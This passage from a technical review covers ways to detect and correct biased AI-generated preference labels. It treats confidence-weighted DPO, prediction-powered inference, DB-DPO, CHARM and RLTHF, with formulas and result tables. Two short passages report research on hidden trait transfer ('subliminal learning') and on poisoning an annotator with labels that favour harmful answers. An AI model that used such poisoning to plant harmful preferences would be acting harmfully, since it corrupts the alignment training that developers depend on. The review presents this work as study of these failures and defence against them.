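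Training can also limit how far the student moves from its starting model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with a penalty that was strongest at the beginning and faded to zero. For students trained on a teacher's worked maths solutions, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less reliably. The team did not test preference labels, and Kim and Choi's results give some reason to doubt that the penalty would work there. Their students trained with a similar penalty that did not fade, and still picked up the judge's trait, which required very little movement from the starting model.

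## Weighting and correcting biased labels

A developer who has a biased annotator doesn't have to replace it. Some methods keep its labels and change how much each one counts, or use a small set of human labels to correct the rest. Several of them also use model probabilities, which do three different jobs in this field:

- In CDR, the ratio of an answer's probabilities under two models is the score, so it decides which answer becomes the chosen one.
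- In confidence weighting, an annotator has already picked an answer, and the probability it gives to that pick decides how much the pair counts.
- In dataset correction, a ratio compares how likely two sources were to produce the same pair of answers. It carries no information about which answer is better, though researchers call it a density ratio too.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* builds on Tao and Li's weak annotators. Its method is confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO). The annotator is OPT-125M or Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained as a reward model on human labels for 30% of the pairs. It scores both answers in each remaining pair and marks the higher-scoring one, A, as chosen over B. The method then multiplies the student's loss for that pair by

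C = 2 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 1.

The weight is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. A pair with a gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10 and a pair with a gap of 3 gets 0.91, so the second counts about nine times as much.

At the start of DPO training, the weight shrinks the update exactly as a soft label would. Later, a soft label stops changing the student once the student's preference matches the annotator's probability, while a hard label with a low weight keeps strengthening the student's preference for the chosen response, only more slowly. The study found that its formula worked better than three other weights, but it reports no comparison with soft labels.

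The results below give the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the student's answer above the SFT model's. They are averages over the harmless, helpful and combined versions of Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Student | Human labels | Annotator's labels, equal weights | Most confident 30% only | Confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 65.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
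| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 72.7 |

Weighting helped both students, and it worked better than discarding the less confident pairs. According to the abstract, using 20% of the human labels can beat using all of them, but this rests on a score of 70.3 against 69.7, from single training runs. With 30% of the labels, the average lead over the full human-labelled data was 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5 7B.

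The human baseline is unreliable, however. For OPT-1.3B on the combined dialogue data, it is 64.4 in one table and 71.5 in another, while the confidence-weighted student scored 69.9. The SFT models also differed, because each had trained on the answers its own annotator chose. If human choices produced a better SFT model, the student trained on human labels had to beat a stronger model. In a direct comparison for Qwen2.5 7B, which avoids this problem, the confidence-weighted student's answers scored higher than those of the student trained on human labels on more than half the prompts in each of the four datasets.

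### When the annotator is confidently wrong

Confidence weights work if most of the annotator's errors are on pairs of similar quality. Tao and Li's results suggest this is often so, since OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people on such pairs.

The CW-PO paper also examines cases where the annotator disagreed with the human label at a confidence above 0.9. In some, the human label looks wrong. When a user asked which foods curb the appetite, the annotator preferred an answer listing salads, whole grains, beans and nuts, but the human label favoured one about drinking water and exercising. In another case, the user wanted to get away with not paying taxes. One answer said to download something from a browser, and the other gave a web address for it. The annotator's confidence in the first was 0.9999, although neither answers the question. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair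 has a clear winner.

A confident but wrong label gets almost full weight, while the pairs around it lose weight. The problem is worst when the bias is consistent. For example, an annotator that has learned to favour length will tend to be most confident where the lengths differ most, so the weights will favour the pairs most affected by the bias.

The team tested a related failure by corrupting the annotator's training data with labels that marked harmful answers as preferred. As the corrupted share rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1. With Tao and Li's unweighted method, the score fell further, from 70.1 to 62.2, so the weights reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

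Confidence is also unreliable on unfamiliar answers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 3B wrote new answers throughout training and the small annotator labelled them. The weighted student scored 55.1 on dialogue, about the same as with Tao and Li's method (56.3). With a separately trained reward model of similar size, the student reached 85.3.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Confidence scores can't be used to detect a bias that doesn't lower the annotator's confidence. Measuring such a bias requires human labels on some of the same pairs. The usual technique is prediction-powered inference, which takes an estimate based on many machine labels and subtracts the error found on a small human-labelled sample.

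Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them. The judge and people both label another 200 pairs, drawn at random. The judge picks the longer answer in 70% of these and people in 58%, so the judge's bias is 12 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 70 − 12, or 58%.

The human labels alone also give 58%, so here the correction only makes the estimate more precise, because we can use the large set to check whether the 200 pairs are typical. If the judge had picked the longer answer in 73% of the 200 pairs, that sample would probably have too many pairs in which the longer answer looks better, and the corrected estimate would be 70 − (73 − 58), or 55%.

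The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Let p be the judge's rate, θ the human rate, d the share of pairs on which they disagree, and N and n the sizes of the large and small sets. For labels with two possible values, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula equivalent to

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − (p − θ)²)/n.

If the judge and people disagree on 20% of the 200 pairs, the variance is 0.21/10,000 + (0.20 − 0.0144)/200, or 0.00095, which gives a standard error of about 3.1 points. With the human labels alone, the variance is 0.58 × 0.42/200, or 0.00122, and the standard error is 3.5 points. The ratio of the two variances is 1.28, so adding the judge's labels to the 200 human labels gives the same precision as about 257 human labels alone.

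The ten thousand judge labels therefore add as much information as 57 more human labels would. Another ten thousand would add almost nothing, because the large set already contributes only 2% of the variance. A better judge would help much more. If the judge disagreed with the human labels 12% of the time, the lowest rate possible with a 12-point bias, the 200 human labels would be as informative as about 444 without a judge. At 30% disagreement, they would be only as informative as 168, so the developer would have been better off ignoring the judge.

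A developer can avoid that loss by averaging the corrected estimate with the estimate from human labels alone. In the original example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.63, which makes the 200 labels as useful as about 305. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that with large samples, using a weight estimated from the data never does worse than using human labels alone. The correction can still make the estimate worse when there are very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

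The percentage of matching labels can also mislead. If people preferred the longer answer in 95% of pairs, a judge that always picked the longer one would agree with them 95% of the time, yet its labels would add nothing to the estimate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones determines how many human labels can be saved. It also shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can be worth more than doubling the number of human labels. In the paper's experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit applies to evaluation rather than training, but it matters to anyone testing a student model that is at least as accurate as its judge.

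The corrected 58% is also only an estimate of what people choose. It includes any bias people have towards length, which BA-DPO tries to separate from their other preferences.

### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to DPO. Their method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO), needs a large set of AI-labelled pairs and a small set with both AI and human labels. Write ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair. The new loss is

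loss = L − B,

L = average over the AI-labelled pairs of ℓ(AI label),

B = average over the human-labelled pairs of w · [ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ].

L is the ordinary DPO loss on the judge's labels. B estimates how much those labels distort the loss, and the weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets.

When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero and the pair has no effect. When they disagree, the bracket is −log σ(u) + log σ(−u) = −u, where u is the margin by which the student's implicit rewards favour the judge's choice. If u is 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.47 under the judge's label and 0.97 under the human one, so the bracket is −0.5. Subtracting it adds 0.5 to the loss, so the student can lower its loss by moving away from the judge's choice.

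This part of the loss has no lower limit, so a student that memorised the disputed pairs could keep reducing it by lowering u. The theory rules this out by assuming that rewards stay within fixed bounds, but in practice a developer would need to watch for it.

The weight w is a density ratio:

w = [ π_AI(A|x) / π_H(A|x) ] · [ π_AI(B|x) / π_H(B|x) ].

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set, and π_H is the source of the answers in the human-labelled set. If π_AI was twice as likely as π_H to write answer A and one and a half times as likely to write answer B, the pair gets a weight of 3, because such pairs are three times as common in the AI-labelled set, whose labels need correcting. The source of the answers in an existing human dataset is often unknown, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to predict which set a pair came from. If the sets are the same size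 and the classifier gives a pair a probability of 0.75 of coming from the AI set, the pair gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3.

The team built a known bias into each of three small judges. One favoured the first answer, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text it found probable. A sentiment model supplied the target labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue. The experiments used no human labelling. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63 to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table gives win rates in per cent, against the SFT model for reviews and against the datasets' own answers for the other tasks.

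| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to a student trained entirely on target labels. The gains on dialogue are small relative to the 1.9-point margin of error on each figure, which excludes variation between training runs. But the improvement appears in every row, including those where the evaluator had not supplied the labels.

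The density ratio contributed little. On summaries, the score with Haiku as the evaluator was 74.0 when every weight was set to 1, so the subtraction alone produced about 2.2 points of the 2.8-point gain. The number of target labels mattered more. With 5% of a 14,764-prompt pool labelled (about 740 pairs), DB-DPO scored 69.5 and ordinary DPO scored 67.1. With 30% labelled, they scored 76.3 and 72.5.

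These comparisons don't include a student trained only on the 20% of pairs with target labels. The correction has to beat that baseline, as in the example with 200 pairs. These judges disagreed with the target on at least a third of pairs, but a student may still benefit from the variety of the extra prompts, so the simple calculation doesn't show whether the correction would beat the baseline.

The guarantees for DB-DPO assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both sets draw on the same kinds of prompts, and that any answer in the AI-labelled set could also have appeared in the human-labelled set. For example, if people had labelled only short answers, no weighting could show how they would judge long ones. The error bound contains the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate reduces that part of the bound as much as doubling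 the number of human labels.

A companion method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It uses new answers at each step to estimate directly how often people would prefer the student's answers to the reference model's, and subtracts the judge's measured bias. On summaries, DIPO scored 69.8 with Haiku as the evaluator, compared with 65.6 for the uncorrected version, but with GPT-6 Luna it scored slightly lower, 67.0 compared with 67.7. Adding a term for the human labels raised DIPO's scores to 75.8 with Haiku and 72.2 with GPT-6 Luna. That term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the improvement may not come entirely from the human labels.

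### Calibrating against human votes

Bias can also be corrected without human labels on individual pairs, if people have already compared the models that wrote the answers. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which summarise users' votes between models. They found that reward models greatly overrated some models, especially Gemma 2 9B SimPO, a small model tuned on preference pairs.

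The difference between two Elo ratings implies a win rate:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)),

where O is the overrated model and R a reference model, here GPT-4o mini. A model rated 50 points below the reference should win 43% of the time. If the reward model's scores imply 80%, CHARM looks for a fixed offset that brings the average back to 43% when added to all of the overrated model's scores. Suppose the offset is −1.7. An answer that led by 1 point now loses, and one that led by 3 still wins. The team relabelled answers to 20,000 prompts in this way and trained the reward model further on the new labels.

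Training with the offset raised an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model's average score from 69.9 to 71.5 on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences between answers, and from 68.7 to 73.9 on the benchmark's chat section. Training on the same pairs without the offset gave an average of 70.0, so almost all of the gain came from the offset. Across five reward models, the average gain was only 0.7 points, and the model that had overrated Gemma least got slightly worse. A Qwen2.5 7B student trained on the corrected Skywork labels gained 0.9 to 2.8 points on four measures of instruction-following, compared with changes of −0.6 to +0.4 for the uncorrected labels.

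A single offset is crude because it lowers the score of every answer from the overrated model, good or bad. Before the correction, answers with emojis were chosen 2.4 times as often as they were rejected. Afterwards, they were rejected more often than chosen. The preference for bold type also reversed, while the slight preference for length stayed the same. Using a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt raised the RM-Bench score by another 0.9 points. The method also treats arena votes as the standard, including any preference for length in those votes.

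### Sending selected pairs to people

Human labels are worth more on pairs that the judge gets wrong, if a developer can find them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first have GPT-4o label every pair and train a reward model on the result. They then sort the pairs by the reward model's score for GPT-4o's chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. This gap predicts which labels are wrong:

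- A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels, and it usually matches the human one.
- A strongly negative gap means that the reward model contradicts the label it was trained on. These labels are so often wrong that the method can reverse them without asking anyone.
- People label pairs starting just above that group, where the gap is low and the right answer is uncertain.

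The next reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats for several rounds. To save effort, the team ran these rounds on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels on 6% of the full dataset. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels on 7%. These figures are well above those of Lee and colleagues' reward models, which used only human labels, so the labels in this experiment may have been cleaner than usual.

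The team then trained students with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with the SFT model's.

| Labels | Dialogue win rate | Summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, human labels clearly helped more when spent on selected pairs than on random ones, but the differences on summaries were small. The team attributes the method's advantage over purely human labels to its filtering, which also removes some noisy human labels.

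Besides finding the right pairs, the method included each human label four times in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels. These two steps raised accuracy on dialogue after five rounds from 75.8% to 87.7%. Without them, the few human labels apparently had little effect among the many wrong AI labels.

Routing, like confidence weighting, is poor at catching consistent biases. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers, the reward model learns to do so too, and the biased labels get large positive gaps. People check some of these confident pairs, but the checked pairs make up less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to catch a badly misunderstood task but may miss a moderate bias. The human labels collected on other pairs can't simply replace the 200 in the earlier example, because that calculation needs a random sample and these pairs were selected for being difficult. A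 developer who wants to use both routing and that calculation has to set aside part of the human budget for pairs drawn at random.
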